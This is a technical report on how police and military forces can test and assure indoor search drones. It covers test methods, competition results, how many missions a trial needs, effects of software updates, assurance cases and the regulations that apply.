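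The test starts with the drone hovering in the middle of the room. The handbook recommends turning the drone on the spot three times, first with the camera level, then tilted down, then tilted up. The operator calls out the direction of each gap, down to the smallest readable one. The timer stops after the last target the drone can inspect. In the operational version, the operator stands away from the room with their back to the doorway and works only from the screen. The testers can also record the flight and read the targets from the video afterwards.

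The table shows Norton and colleagues' 2022 results for seven drones, all in the operational version and without zoom. "Detail" is the average width of the smallest readable gap, so lower is better.

| Drone | Targets seen | Time, read live | Detail, read live | Time, recorded | Detail, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skydio X2D | 100% | 6.6 min | 2.7 mm | 3.6 min | 2.2 mm |
| Parrot ANAFI USA | 100% | 4.6 min | 3.0 mm | 2.1 min | 2.9 mm |
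| Flyability Elios 2 | 100% | 5.0 min | 5.5 mm | 2.0 min | 2.8 mm |
| Lumenier Nighthawk V3 | 100% | 4.0 min | 7.1 mm | 4.0 min | 6.9 mm |
| Vantage Vesper | 96% | 3.6 min | 3.0 mm | 2.4 min | 2.8 mm |
| Cleo Dronut | 93% | 3.4 min | 11.2 mm | 1.4 min | 7.7 mm |
| FLIR Black Hornet | 83% | 5.2 min | 7.8 mm | 5.2 min | 7.4 mm |

The Elios 2's recording showed details half the size of those its operator could read during the flight, so a team waiting at the door would not have had that finer detail. The report's "best in class" label, which requires 90 per cent of targets and detail of 3 millimetres or better, also needs some caution. The Vesper's recording meets both conditions, but the report leaves the drone off the list without explanation.

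The X2D's operator needed 6.6 minutes to read the 28 eye charts in one small, otherwise empty room. At that pace, a 20-minute battery like the R10's would last for three rooms. A real search should go faster, because a crew looking for people doesn't have to read charts. In a 360-degree mode, the X2D recorded the whole room in 24 seconds, although the smallest readable detail grew to 19 millimetres. That level of detail may well be enough to notice a standing adult, but the test can't confirm it because nobody is in the room.

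Like NIST's lane, the test therefore scores what a person can read in the live or recorded picture, not automated detection. Its coverage figure is also narrower than coverage in a search, because it is the share of the 28 targets that the camera could view, and every target faces the open middle of an empty room. A drone that scores 100 per cent could still miss the floor behind a bed in a real search. The handbook mentions a possible future version with standard obstructions.

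DECISIVE also used a military site, the Muscatatuck Urban Training Center, where two of the test buildings are made of shipping containers. The tests there included radio range and mapping, but none of the 20 methods has a crew search a whole building for people. The second phase added a test of clearing buildings from the outside. Norton and colleagues found that the Nighthawk inspected a complex building in 11 minutes but resolved only 19-millimetre details on average, while the ANAFI USA took 18 minutes and resolved 1.9-millimetre details. Results therefore need to include both time and detail, because a faster inspection is not necessarily better.

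### NIST's scenarios with actors

NIST and its partners staged whole emergencies at the October 2021 event in Perry, Georgia. NIST's *Emergency Response Robots Project Report* (2021) describes actors playing attackers, victims and rescuers amid simulated gunshots, fire and smoke. In a bus hostage scene, one drone dropped a mobile phone to open communications while another watched the bus.

After each live demonstration, which NIST did not score, the team put its bucket targets in the same setting, and pilots flew a set sequence of inspections for up to 100 points. Bucket stands replaced the actors on the roof of a flooded house. At a simulated plane crash, a hand warmer inside a bucket represented a survivor partly buried in wreckage.

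Two of the scenarios resemble an indoor search. In a partly collapsed building, NIST spread the targets across individual rooms, so a pilot who skipped a room lost points. In a dark tunnel, it placed targets inside an overturned railway carriage to measure how far inside the carriage a drone could find victims and suspicious packages. Both scores measure how completely a pilot inspected a set of planned positions, not whether the crew would have found someone in an unmarked position.

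The trainers also set up the pilot station close to the overturned carriage instead of at the tunnel entrance, to reduce radio problems and flight time. That made sense for training but removed one of the main difficulties of a real search. The report explains the scoring but doesn't list any scores.

Police training sites have used the same approach. In January 2023, NIST invited responders and the public to the San Antonio police training facility to fly its tests and scenarios by day and night, in what it called familiarisation flights. Its test series includes scenarios in interior rooms, with targets at heights of one and two metres. Pilots may use assistive or autonomous features, so a good score doesn't show how much the software contributed.

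### Competitions with published results

The DARPA Triage Challenge scores robots on finding people. In autumn 2025, nine teams sent aerial and ground robots to two courses: a crashed C-130 transport aircraft and a night ambush. DARPA's *Systems Competition* lists smoke, dust, complete darkness, walking casualties and people under a shallow layer of rubble among the possible difficulties. Each run lasted less than 30 minutes. The task was harder than in 2024, when, according to DARPA's *Challenge Event 2*, teams did not have to report where casualties were or operate fully autonomously.

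DARPA (2025) ranked a team named DART first with 728 points, 536 from one course and 192 from the other. Three teams beat DART on the course where it scored 192. One of them, UAS-DTU, scored 278 there but 109 on the other course, and placed fifth overall. A buyer who had watched only one course could easily have picked a different winner.

Readers also can't tell from the points how many people each team missed. A team earned 5 points for locating a casualty within a set distance and up to 20 more for assessing the injuries correctly. It earned nothing for a casualty its robots never found. Leaving aside bonuses for speed, a team could reach 50 points by locating ten casualties and assessing none of them, or by locating two and assessing both perfectly. The scoring suits a triage competition, where assessment matters most, but a police team would need to know how many people the robots missed.

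The organisation of the challenge is a better model for drone trials than its scoring. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) is dated 1 August, more than three months before the finals scheduled for 6 to 13 November. Every team faces the same scenario and learns only the general setting beforehand, such as a battlefield or a building that collapsed in an earthquake. DARPA tracks each actor's position in real time (DARPA, 2026), and a separate Navy organisation developed the monitoring and scoring system. Hughes and colleagues could check during a run that their reports were reaching DARPA's server, so the organisers received the team's answers before anyone revealed the correct ones.

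The teams had some preparation, because DARPA holds practice workshops with scenes similar to those in the next event. Its photographs from a 2025 workshop show a C-130 crash and a night ambush, the two themes it later scored. The layouts may have changed, but the results probably come from robots whose developers knew roughly what to expect.

Military drone teams also compete at clearing rooms. Herlick (2025), in *Army Drone Team advances tactics at drone crucible competition*, describes a US Army team competing in the close-quarters part of an event at Camp Blanding, Florida, in December 2025. No public trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how many hidden people a drone's crew missed inside a building.

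### What a sound trial requires

To estimate how often crews with a certain drone will report an occupied room as empty, a police force must define failure before the first flight. A simple rule is that a mission fails if the crew reports any occupied room as fully searched with nobody found. A crew could satisfy this rule by marking every room "not fully searched", so the force must also set a minimum share of rooms to complete. Some of the houses must also be empty, because otherwise a detector that reported a person in every room would never fail.

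The rules must also cover abandoned runs. In DECISIVE's takeoff tests, Norton and colleagues usually moved on to the next condition if the first attempt failed or looked unsafe. The X2D tried to climb to 3 metres after takeoff. On its only attempt under an obstruction at 2.4 metres, about the height of a bedroom ceiling, its antennas hit the obstruction. The results table gives no success rate for that condition. Stopping was reasonable, but if a trial leaves such runs out of its total, its result won't reflect the conditions in which the drone did worst.

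Someone outside the manufacturer should choose the buildings and hide the people. If the developers have flown in a building before, they may have adjusted the software to suit it, even unintentionally. That person can draw the number of occupants, their rooms and their positions at random, including under beds or blankets and inside wardrobes. Tracking tags can record where everyone is during the flight. Staff watching the operator shouldn't know the hiding places, because a glance could give one away. Volunteers can't safely lie in thick smoke, so heated manikins have to replace them. Manikins may be easier or harder to detect than real people, so the force should report results for them separately.

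Testers also need to vary the light, smoke, doors and radio link, again by random draw so that nobody can favour the easy combinations. The X2D took off from a flat surface in all ten attempts with the lights on, but in none of the five in darkness. Testers can close a door behind the drone, or cut the radio link at a moment the crew can't predict. Temperature may matter too, and a short flight on a cool morning would not reveal problems caused by heat. In extreme desert heat, the Nova 2's computer slowed down, so Shield AI had the software track fewer visual features.

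The crews should be ordinary officers with their usual training, working with one battery and a deadline. In its tests, NIST compares pilots with an "expert", whom the manufacturer typically provides. An expert's score is a useful target for training, but most crews will score lower. Several crews should take part, because one unusually good pilot could hide a weakness in the software.

A demonstration can look as realistic as a trial. The Nova's 2017 flight through a mock house in Tampa was a demonstration, and the public account of it doesn't give enough information to calculate a failure rate. Shield AI also reports nearly daily flight tests of the Nova 2, in its laboratory and in real-world conditions, but doesn't say how many flights failed. Such tests help engineers fix problems, but outsiders can't tell from them how often problems still occur.

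### How many missions are enough?

Suppose a drone and its crew fail in a share *p* of missions, and the missions are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of failure in another. The probability of *n* missions in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is just 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

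If the true failure rate were higher than this, so many successes in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

| Missions, all successful | 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A drone that completes five missions perfectly could still fail nearly half the time. Even a perfect record in 90 runs, such as the Elios 2's in the collision tests, is compatible with a failure rate of 3.3 per cent.

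The success rate that a test can demonstrate depends heavily on the chosen confidence level. At 80 per cent confidence, which the DECISIVE handbook uses in some of its examples, ten successes without a failure show a success rate of at least 85 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the same result shows a rate of at least only 74 per cent. Norton and colleagues also state that ten successes and one failure demonstrate a 75 per cent success rate with 85 per cent confidence, but the exact calculation gives 80 per cent confidence.

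To show a failure rate below 1 per cent, a force needs 299 missions without a failure. If it allows for one failure, it needs 473 missions, and for two it needs 628. If each mission takes an hour, including resetting the house, 299 missions take more than seven 40-hour weeks.

A drone that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, it has a 22 per cent chance (0.995²⁹⁹) of completing 299 missions in a row without a failure. Planning for 473 missions with at most one failure raises its chance of passing to about 32 per cent. To be reasonably sure of passing, a manufacturer needs a drone whose true failure rate is several times lower than the permitted rate.

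The force has to choose the number of missions in advance. A drone that fails in 5 per cent of missions has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 59 in a row. If the manufacturer runs five separate batches of 59 and publishes only the best, the chance that the published batch has no failures rises to 22 per cent. The same problem arises if the manufacturer blames each failure on the pilot or a loose cable and restarts the count.

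Success in the whole trial is also weak evidence about a condition that came up rarely. If ten of the 299 missions involved smoke, ten successes in smoke give an upper bound of 26 per cent on the failure rate in smoke, however well the drone did in clear air. Empty rooms provide no evidence about misses, because there is nobody to miss. To show that the crew misses the occupants of fewer than 1 per cent of occupied rooms, the trial needs 299 independent occupied rooms without a miss. The chance that a room reported empty is occupied depends on how many rooms were occupied to begin with, as well as the miss rate.

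If a trial of 299 missions had no failures, it would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of missions fail when similar crews fly the tested version of the drone in similar buildings and conditions. It would not show that the drone never misses anyone, or that it would do as well in a warehouse if all the test buildings were houses.

### Why ten buildings are not 300

Missions in the same building are rarely independent. A mirrored wardrobe that confuses the detector on one visit, for example, may confuse it on every visit. Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-building correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 when missions in one building are no more alike than missions in different buildings, and 1 when every mission in a building has the same result, so that repeat missions there add no information.

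If a trial has *N* missions in total, with *m* in each building, it carries about as much information as

*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent missions. Suppose a force flies 300 missions, 30 in each of ten buildings, and the correlation is 0.1. The denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.1, or 3.9, so the 300 missions are worth about 77 independent ones. With no failures, the bound is 3.8 per cent instead of 1.0.

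The table gives the same calculation for other ways of dividing 300 successful missions, all with a correlation of 0.1.

| Buildings | Missions in each | Equivalent independent missions | 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 30 | 10 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 30 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 300 | 10 | 27% |

Extra flights cannot fully make up for a shortage of buildings. As the number of missions per building grows, the equivalent number of independent missions approaches the number of buildings divided by the correlation between missions in the same building. With ten buildings and a correlation of 0.1, that limit is 100, so even a million successful flights could not bring the upper bound on the failure rate below about 3 per cent. With 100 buildings, four successful missions in each would be enough to show a failure rate below 1 per cent.

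These figures are approximate. A trial with no failures can't show how strongly failures cluster within buildings, so the force would have to estimate the correlation from earlier trials with some failures, or from a related measurement, such as how much the detector's recall varies from house to house. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. At 0.3, the 300 missions in ten buildings would be equivalent to about 31 independent missions.

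Mock buildings may also be more alike than real ones. Two container buildings at Muscatatuck share steel walls and similar proportions, so a drone that copes with one will probably cope with the other. A training site can add variety with movable partitions, different wallpaper and furniture from several real homes. Changing only the hiding places would not help much if other features, such as a wardrobe mirror, stayed in place. Using the same crew also makes results correlated across buildings, because a pilot who forgets to look behind doors will forget in every building.

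### What a software update does to old results

A trial tests one version of the software, and its results may not hold after an update. The Teal Golden Eagle is the clearest public example. In the first phase of DECISIVE, it took off successfully in every attempt, across nine conditions with ten attempts planned for each. Norton and colleagues report that a mandatory update then appeared to make the drone fly worse indoors, and they judged it too unstable for several other indoor tests. The published tables still list it among the best drones for takeoff.

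Treating those takeoffs as 90 independent trials would have given a bound of 3.3 per cent. The calculation was still correct after the update, but the bound applied to software that users could no longer choose to fly. The researchers don't present a before-and-after comparison, so the update may not have been the only cause.

An update to a learned component is particularly hard to judge from its description. A detector retrained to find more people in the dark may miss more people lying on the floor, even if its average score improves. Changes to other components can also matter. For example, a new map display may take up computing time and make the avoidance software react later.

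Repeating 299 missions after every update is impractical. If a trial takes two months and the manufacturer issues an update every month, the results will be out of date before the trial ends. The force can first run both versions of the detector on the recordings from the old trial. If the outputs are identical, the old detection results probably still apply, as long as the new version runs as fast on the drone. If the outputs differ, the force can concentrate new flights on the rooms and people involved. Recordings can't test a change to the flight software, so the force needs to fly new missions, starting with the layouts where the old version came closest to failing.

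This approach depends on the manufacturer saying what has changed and letting the force keep the old version until testing is complete. If an update is mandatory, like the Golden Eagle's, the force cannot keep the old version.

### Counting earlier evidence

A force can use what it knew before the trial. Bayesian statistics begins with a prior, which sets out how probable each failure rate seemed before the new results, and updates it with each mission. If every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely at the start, 298 missions without a failure give a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 1 per cent. That is almost as many missions as the calculation without a prior requires.

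Counting earlier missions can save much more testing. Suppose the previous software version completed 200 independent missions without a failure, and the force decides to count each as half a mission with the new version. The force then needs 198 new missions instead of 298. This saving depends on the choice of one half. If the update completely changed the detector's behaviour, the old missions should not count at all, and the force would be 100 missions short.

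A confident prior can reduce the number of missions needed even further. Suppose the force believes that the drone's failure rate is either 0.1 per cent (good) or 5 per cent (bad). If it considers the two equally likely, it needs 59 missions without a failure to be 95 per cent sure that the drone is good. If laboratory tests have already made it 90 per cent sure, it needs only 15. But a bad drone would complete 15 missions without a failure 46 per cent of the time, so most of the final confidence comes from the laboratory tests. The calculation also rules out a failure rate of 2 per cent before the first flight, because the prior doesn't include it.

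Prior evidence is strongest when it comes from real missions with the same software, similar buildings and ordinary crews. Simulated flights are cheaper, and a manufacturer could produce a million of them, but they can be badly misleading. In the earlier example of a glass partition, the drone nearly always succeeded in the simulator but failed in most of its real runs. A force that gave the simulated runs full weight would begin its trial almost convinced that the drone could handle glass. The force should first check the simulator against real flights in the conditions that matter, and give no weight to simulated results for conditions where the two disagree.

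## The evidence an assurance case needs

A police team outside a bedroom must decide whether to act on a drone's report that nobody is inside. An assurance case for that decision uses results from datasets, trials and monitors to argue for a single claim: "in these operating conditions, the team may rely on the drone's report that a room is empty".

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides safety cases into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a fact, such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a developer might claim that the detector finds people lying down, and offer its recall in ten test houses as evidence. The argument would be that those houses resemble the ones police search. If all ten were tidy show homes,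 the recall figure could be correct without supporting the claim.

Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and narrower claims below it. The empty-room claim depends on at least five narrower claims. The drone's position estimate must place it in the right room, its sensors must view every place a person could be, and its detector must find anyone there. The software must withhold its report if perception fails during the search. Finally, the room must stay empty after the drone leaves.

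### From the hazard to a requirement

If the drone reports an occupied room as empty, officers may walk in unprepared or rescuers may leave a casualty behind. To turn this hazard into a requirement, a force has to decide what fraction of occupied rooms the drone may report as empty, for example at most 1 in 100.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lists three sources for setting an acceptable level of risk: the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the judgement of people who know the work. A police force could start with existing performance by measuring how often officers who look into a room from the doorway miss someone.

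The drone finds an occupant with probability *cs*, its coverage multiplied by its sensitivity, so the requirement is

1 − *cs* ≤ 0.01, or *cs* ≥ 0.99

| Coverage | Sensitivity needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.0% |
| 99.8% | 99.2% |
| 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 100% |
| 95% | Impossible |

At 95 per cent coverage, even a perfect detector would miss the occupants of 5 rooms in 100, so improving the detector alone could not meet the requirement. A manufacturer could easily make the mistake of improving the detector instead of the coverage, because 95 per cent coverage sounds thorough and a better detector is easier to advertise than a search that includes the insides of wardrobes.

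The drone can still meet the requirement if it measures coverage separately for each room. Suppose it views every possible hiding place in 90 of 100 occupied rooms, but only half of them in the other ten, so average coverage is 95 per cent. If the software gives a verdict on all 100 rooms, a perfect detector misses five occupants on average. If it instead marks the ten rooms as "not fully searched", a perfect detector misses nobody, and one with 99 per cent sensitivity misses about one person in the remaining 90. The assurance case then depends heavily on the coverage measurement, because the software must recognise that a closed wardrobe has not been searched.

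The allowance also has to cover errors other than gaps in coverage and missed detections. Because of drift, the drone may assign a detection to the next room, and an occupant may move during the search. If the developer allows 0.1 per cent for each of these errors, coverage times sensitivity has to reach 0.992 instead of 0.99.

In the earlier example, with 200 of 1,000 rooms occupied, a drone that met the requirement would report nobody in 762 rooms. Two of those rooms would be occupied, which is 0.3 per cent instead of 6.9 per cent. If half of all rooms were occupied, the figure would rise to 1 per cent. The force therefore has to specify whether it wants to control the share of occupied rooms that the drone misses or the share of rooms reported empty that are occupied.

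### From a room to a single image

A requirement for rooms does not tell a developer how good the detector must be in each image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through this step for a camera system that warns the pilots of a taxiing aircraft about "no entry" signs. His safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The software examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six, so seven misses cause a failure. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the probability of failure is

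P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The system just meets its target when *p* is 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1 to leave a margin, which corresponds to a recall of 90 per cent.

The same method gives surprisingly easy targets for a drone. Suppose coverage is complete, so that the detector needs 99 per cent sensitivity per visit, and the drone takes 12 images of each occupant. If the software reports a person after a single detection, the detector has to find them in only 32 per cent of images. If the software requires six detections, the figure rises to 77 per cent. Reporting after a single detection would produce more false alarms, which Pai's calculation leaves out.

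These targets are too easy because the misses are not independent, as with people hidden behind furniture. A detector that always finds nine signs out of ten, whatever the image, but never finds the tenth would meet Pai's limit but miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated. He argues that developers may assume independence when they set requirements but must check those requirements by testing the finished system on correlated images. A drone developer can therefore use the calculation to choose a first target for the detector, but the assurance case still needs a direct measurement of how many people the drone finds per visit.

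Correlation also affects how much test data a developer needs. Pai calculates that estimating his detector's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being further out, takes 26,393 independent images. He calls this figure pessimistic and says other methods could reduce it. A drone that took 100 images in each of 264 rooms would collect enough images, but far fewer independent examples, because images of the same room are correlated.

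### Training data and model tests under AMLAS

AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, organises the evidence for a learned component into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends by producing its own part of the assurance argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian detector in a car's emergency brake and lists the 34 pieces of evidence that the process generates. A police force could use that list to decide what to ask a drone manufacturer for.

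Once developers have defined how the detector contributes to the hazard, they turn the safety requirement into one they can test. AMLAS always requires both performance (how well the detector works) and robustness (whether it keeps working as conditions vary). In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a detector must identify any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93", whatever the person's pose. Accuracy would be a poor measure for an empty-room report, because if 93 per cent of rooms are empty, a detector that never reports anyone is 93 per cent accurate. A drone's requirement should instead limit the miss rate, with separate limits for people who are standing, lying down or partly hidden.

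The training and test data have to meet four criteria. The first is relevance, which means that the data resemble actual use. Images from a fixed rig at chest height, for example, may not be relevant to a drone near the ceiling. The second is completeness, which means that the data cover every important variation. Five postures, four light levels, three densities of smoke, four degrees of concealment and ten kinds of room make 2,400 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete data are impossible for most practical systems, but expect developers to identify the gaps and explain why they are acceptable. If nobody has tested for a child under a blanket in smoke, the manufacturer could exclude smoke from the operating conditions.

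The third criterion is the accuracy of the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which a model's errors fell by 30 per cent when researchers changed how three specialists agreed on the labels. Drone data have a more basic problem, because someone who labels images afterwards cannot mark a person they cannot see. The test set will therefore lack the hardest cases unless staff recorded where everyone was during filming.

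The fourth criterion is balance. Hawkins and colleagues describe a kidney-failure detector trained on patients who were 93.6 per cent male, although doctors would also use it for women. An overall score can hide the effect of such an imbalance, as it did for people lying down in Kramer and colleagues' experiment. The assurance case therefore needs results for each group, as well as counts of the training images.

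Developers use one set of data to build the model and another for their own tests. A separate team then verifies the model on a third set that the developers have not seen, and looks for realistic cases that make it fail. If the developers saw those cases, they could train the model to handle them without fixing the underlying weakness.

Mathematical proofs can supplement these tests but may have limited relevance. Hawkins and colleagues note that a network may be proven to give the same answer when pixel values change by less than 0.06, but this is little evidence of how it will perform in rain. The same limitation applies to its performance in a smoky corridor.

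AMLAS covers only the learned component and depends on others having set the system's safety requirements correctly. The force can use it to organise evidence of the detector's sensitivity for the empty-room claim, but needs other sources of evidence on coverage, drift and the crew.

### Adding mission trials and monitors

A mission trial tests the main claim directly, but even the 299 occupied rooms needed to show a miss rate below 1 per cent would leave most of the 2,400 combinations untested. The case therefore needs both component tests, to show which combinations are hard, and mission trials, to reveal failures that occur only when the components and the crew work together.

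The results apply only within the operating conditions, so the case has to define those conditions in measurable terms. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start with a diagram of a car's abilities, such as detecting an obstacle, and list the conditions each one depends on. They then give each condition a unit and divide it into bands. Their twilight band runs from 0.0011 to 10.8 lux, an almost 10,000-fold range. That would be far too wide for an indoor drone, which might find everyone at 10 lux and nobody at 0.01. Developers should set the band limits where the measured miss rate starts to rise.

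During the flight, a monitor has to check that the drone stays within these limits. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car with a pedestrian detector built for daylight, which returns control to the driver when the light falls below a set level. On a search drone, the equivalent is for the monitor to mark the room as "not fully searched". Evidence for the monitor must include how often it marks a room this way when the detector has missed someone.

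The case must also name the software version. Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers may change an AI model outside the system owner's control, so that the approved configuration no longer exists. They are mainly concerned with large language models, but the mandatory update to the Teal Golden Eagle caused a similar problem for the testers at Lowell. If owners record which claims depend on which parts of the software, they can tell what to retest after a change.

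### Attacking the case with defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) express defeaters as sentences that begin with "unless". In one of their examples, a small drone's battery has enough charge to complete the flight, unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. They sort defeaters into seven categories, which the table applies to the empty-room claim.

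| Category | The team may rely on the report, unless... | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | the developer generalises from a few tidy houses | Results from many cluttered, unfamiliar houses |
| Context | smoke thickens after the drone enters | Tests of a monitor that withdraws the report |
| Evidence validity | the test rooms also appeared in the training data | Separate houses chosen by independent testers |
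| Requirements | rescuers need to find every person, but the requirement counts rooms | A separate requirement for people |
| Structure | darkness disables several perception functions together | Measurements of joint failures |
| Adversary | the occupant deliberately hides from the drone | Trials with volunteers who try to avoid detection |
| Uncertainty | the building contains a hazard that nobody anticipated | Field records, though these can never rule it out |

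Some defeaters require more evidence, and others a change in the claim. More training images will not help the software detect an occupant inside a closed wardrobe. The developer has to add another sensor, the crew has to open the door, or the software has to report the wardrobe as unsearched.

The taxonomy is a useful but incomplete checklist. Gohar and colleagues built it from six safety arguments in ten papers, and several of those arguments came from their own work on drones. They have not yet tested whether it helps reviewers find more defeaters, and they warn that fixed categories could discourage people from looking for new ones.

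They also go too far in classing the argument "the drone is safe because it has flown successfully in the last 100 flights" as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that past random events affect future ones. The 100 successes are evidence of safety. If the flights were independent and resembled future ones, we could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 3 per cent. The fallacy is to treat that as proof of safety, or to apply it to conditions the flights did not include.

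A badly argued case can do harm by making people overconfident. Gohar and colleagues link several aviation incidents partly to faulty assurance cases, citing the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006. A force that commissions a case should therefore pay someone outside the manufacturer to look for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and ask to see any that remain unanswered.

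### A lighter case for a drone that only sends video

A drone that only sends video to a pilot needs much less evidence, because no software reports the room as empty. Its manufacturer does not have to show the recall of a person detector or the accuracy of an automatic coverage estimate. The manufacturer can make the narrower claim that the picture is clear and current enough for the pilot to inspect what is in front of the camera, and that the drone can fly without causing unacceptable harm. The supporting evidence includes tests of image detail, video delay, radio range, collisions and behaviour after a lost link. The NIST and DECISIVE methods already measure much of this.

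The lighter case is valid only if officers still enter each room as though someone might be inside. Pai's sign detector similarly backs up pilots who are already looking for signs, so the safety assessment rates its failure as "minor" and allows a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour for the warning function as a whole. That assessment would no longer apply if the pilots stopped looking and waited for the warning.

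The same change can happen gradually in a police team. If officers begin to treat "the pilot saw nobody" as permission to relax, the pilot and drone together have to meet the 0.99 requirement, and the force has to test them together. Detection boxes, or a map that colours searched rooms green, would also strengthen the implied claim, even if the manufacturer still called the product a video drone.

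### What is public and what is missing

The table compares the evidence needed for the full empty-room claim with the evidence found in public sources. The 99.5 per cent figures come from dividing the allowance for misses equally between coverage and sensitivity.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Public | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operating conditions are clear | Measured limits for light, smoke, clutter and speed | Skydio's limits for wind, temperature and large reflective surfaces | Limits for smoke and plain walls |
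| The report refers to the right room | Position errors in furnished buildings | Research systems indoors; one outdoor return test of the X2D | Indoor drift of the R10, X10 and LEMUR 2 |
| The sensors view 99.5% of possible locations | A coverage estimate checked against known hiding places | DECISIVE's sticker test in a bare room | Coverage tests in furnished rooms |
| The detector finds 99.5% of people in view | Sensitivity per visit, by posture, light and smoke, in unfamiliar houses | Fixed-sensor, outdoor and simulated tests | Tests on a drone flying through furnished rooms |
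| The software withdraws unreliable reports | Monitor tests that include joint failures and missed people | Superialist's results on simulated courses with boxes | Tests of a monitor for empty-room reports |
| The whole mission meets the requirement | At least 299 independent occupied rooms without a miss | Demonstrations, inspection scores and casualty-assessment scores | Miss rates for crews searching buildings |
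| The result remains valid in service | Records for each software version, with confirmed locations of occupants | Manufacturers' general reliability claims | Counts of people missed in real searches |

The largest gap is in the evidence about people. A manufacturer may have better unpublished results, and a buyer can ask for them, but the buyer cannot use them in its assurance case until it receives them.

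### Which rules apply in late 2026

The main rules on military autonomy, aviation and AI do not set a maximum miss rate for an indoor surveillance drone, and several do not apply to it.

| Rule or standard | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) | No. It expressly excludes unarmed platforms |
| UK Ministry of Defence JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) | Yes, for AI in UK defence, whether or not the system is armed |
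| EU drone regulation | No, for flight inside a building, under EASA's guidance |
| ASTM F3269, on run-time assurance (2021) | Voluntary |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324, on machine learning in aviation | Unpublished in mid-2025; intended for aviation products |
| EU AI Act (2024) | No, for exclusively military use; possibly, for police |

Directive 3000.09 excludes the surveillance drone itself, but could still cover an autonomous weapon that used the drone's detections to select targets. JSP 936 is broader. It requires UK defence teams to manage the risks of AI throughout a system's life, but leaves them to set performance targets for each system.

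Aviation rules mainly protect other aircraft and people outdoors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) excludes flights in closed spaces, such as houses, mines and silos, from the scope of the EU drone regulation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates the national airspace, which does not include the inside of a house. A drone that takes off in the street may have to follow the outdoor rules until it is inside.

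Aviation guidance on AI could still help a manufacturer build its case. EASA published a second edition of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024 and proposed more detailed specifications for consultation in November 2025. According to Pai, the 2024 guidance does not explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety target. The industry committees behind ARP6983 and ED-324 have drawn on parts of his work but had not published their standard when he wrote in 2025.

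ASTM F3269 covers run-time assurance, which can help prevent a collision. Run-time assurance offers less protection against a false report that a room is empty, because no simpler controller can determine whether someone is inside.

The EU AI Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A model sold to both soldiers and police does not qualify for that exclusion when police use it. The Act restricts police use of real-time facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces and lists certain police systems as high-risk, including some that assess evidence or predict offending. Detecting a person without identifying or assessing them does not clearly fall into any of these categories, but adding facial recognition could bring a system into one. The duties for listed high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

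Purchasing rules therefore have more immediate influence. Skydio says that its R10 is eligible for federal grant programmes because it is on the Blue UAS list. That gives manufacturers a financial reason to meet the list's requirements, but not to measure how many people their drones fail to detect.

### Whether to field early and learn from use

Supporters of early fielding can point out that officers enter buildings every day with or without a drone, and even an imperfect drone may find someone who would have surprised them. Real buildings also contain combinations of clutter, light and behaviour that no test team would think to create. Waiting for a complete assurance case therefore delays both the protection for officers and the chance to learn from real use.

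Skydio is an example of improvement through use. Lawrence reports that its chief executive, Adam Bry, claims failed dock landings have fallen from about 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 1,000, with a goal of 1 in 10,000. The claim comes from the company and concerns outdoor docks, the stations where drones take off and land, so it does not show that an indoor drone correctly reports that a room is empty.

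A dock landing is also unusually easy to learn from, because the drone repeats the same task at known locations and the company can automatically record whether it lands. If a drone misses someone behind a bed, it records the room as empty, and its developers learn of the mistake only if somebody later finds the person and reports it.

The opposing argument is that early success can hide problems that emerge at scale. Austere Aerospace & Defense's *The Prototype Trap*, an opinion article by a writer with a background in aerospace quality, notes that engineers may spend hundreds of hours adjusting the first aircraft, while the hundredth may be very different. Inexperienced operators and inconsistent maintenance add to the variation. The warning is plausible, but the article gives no data on failure rates.

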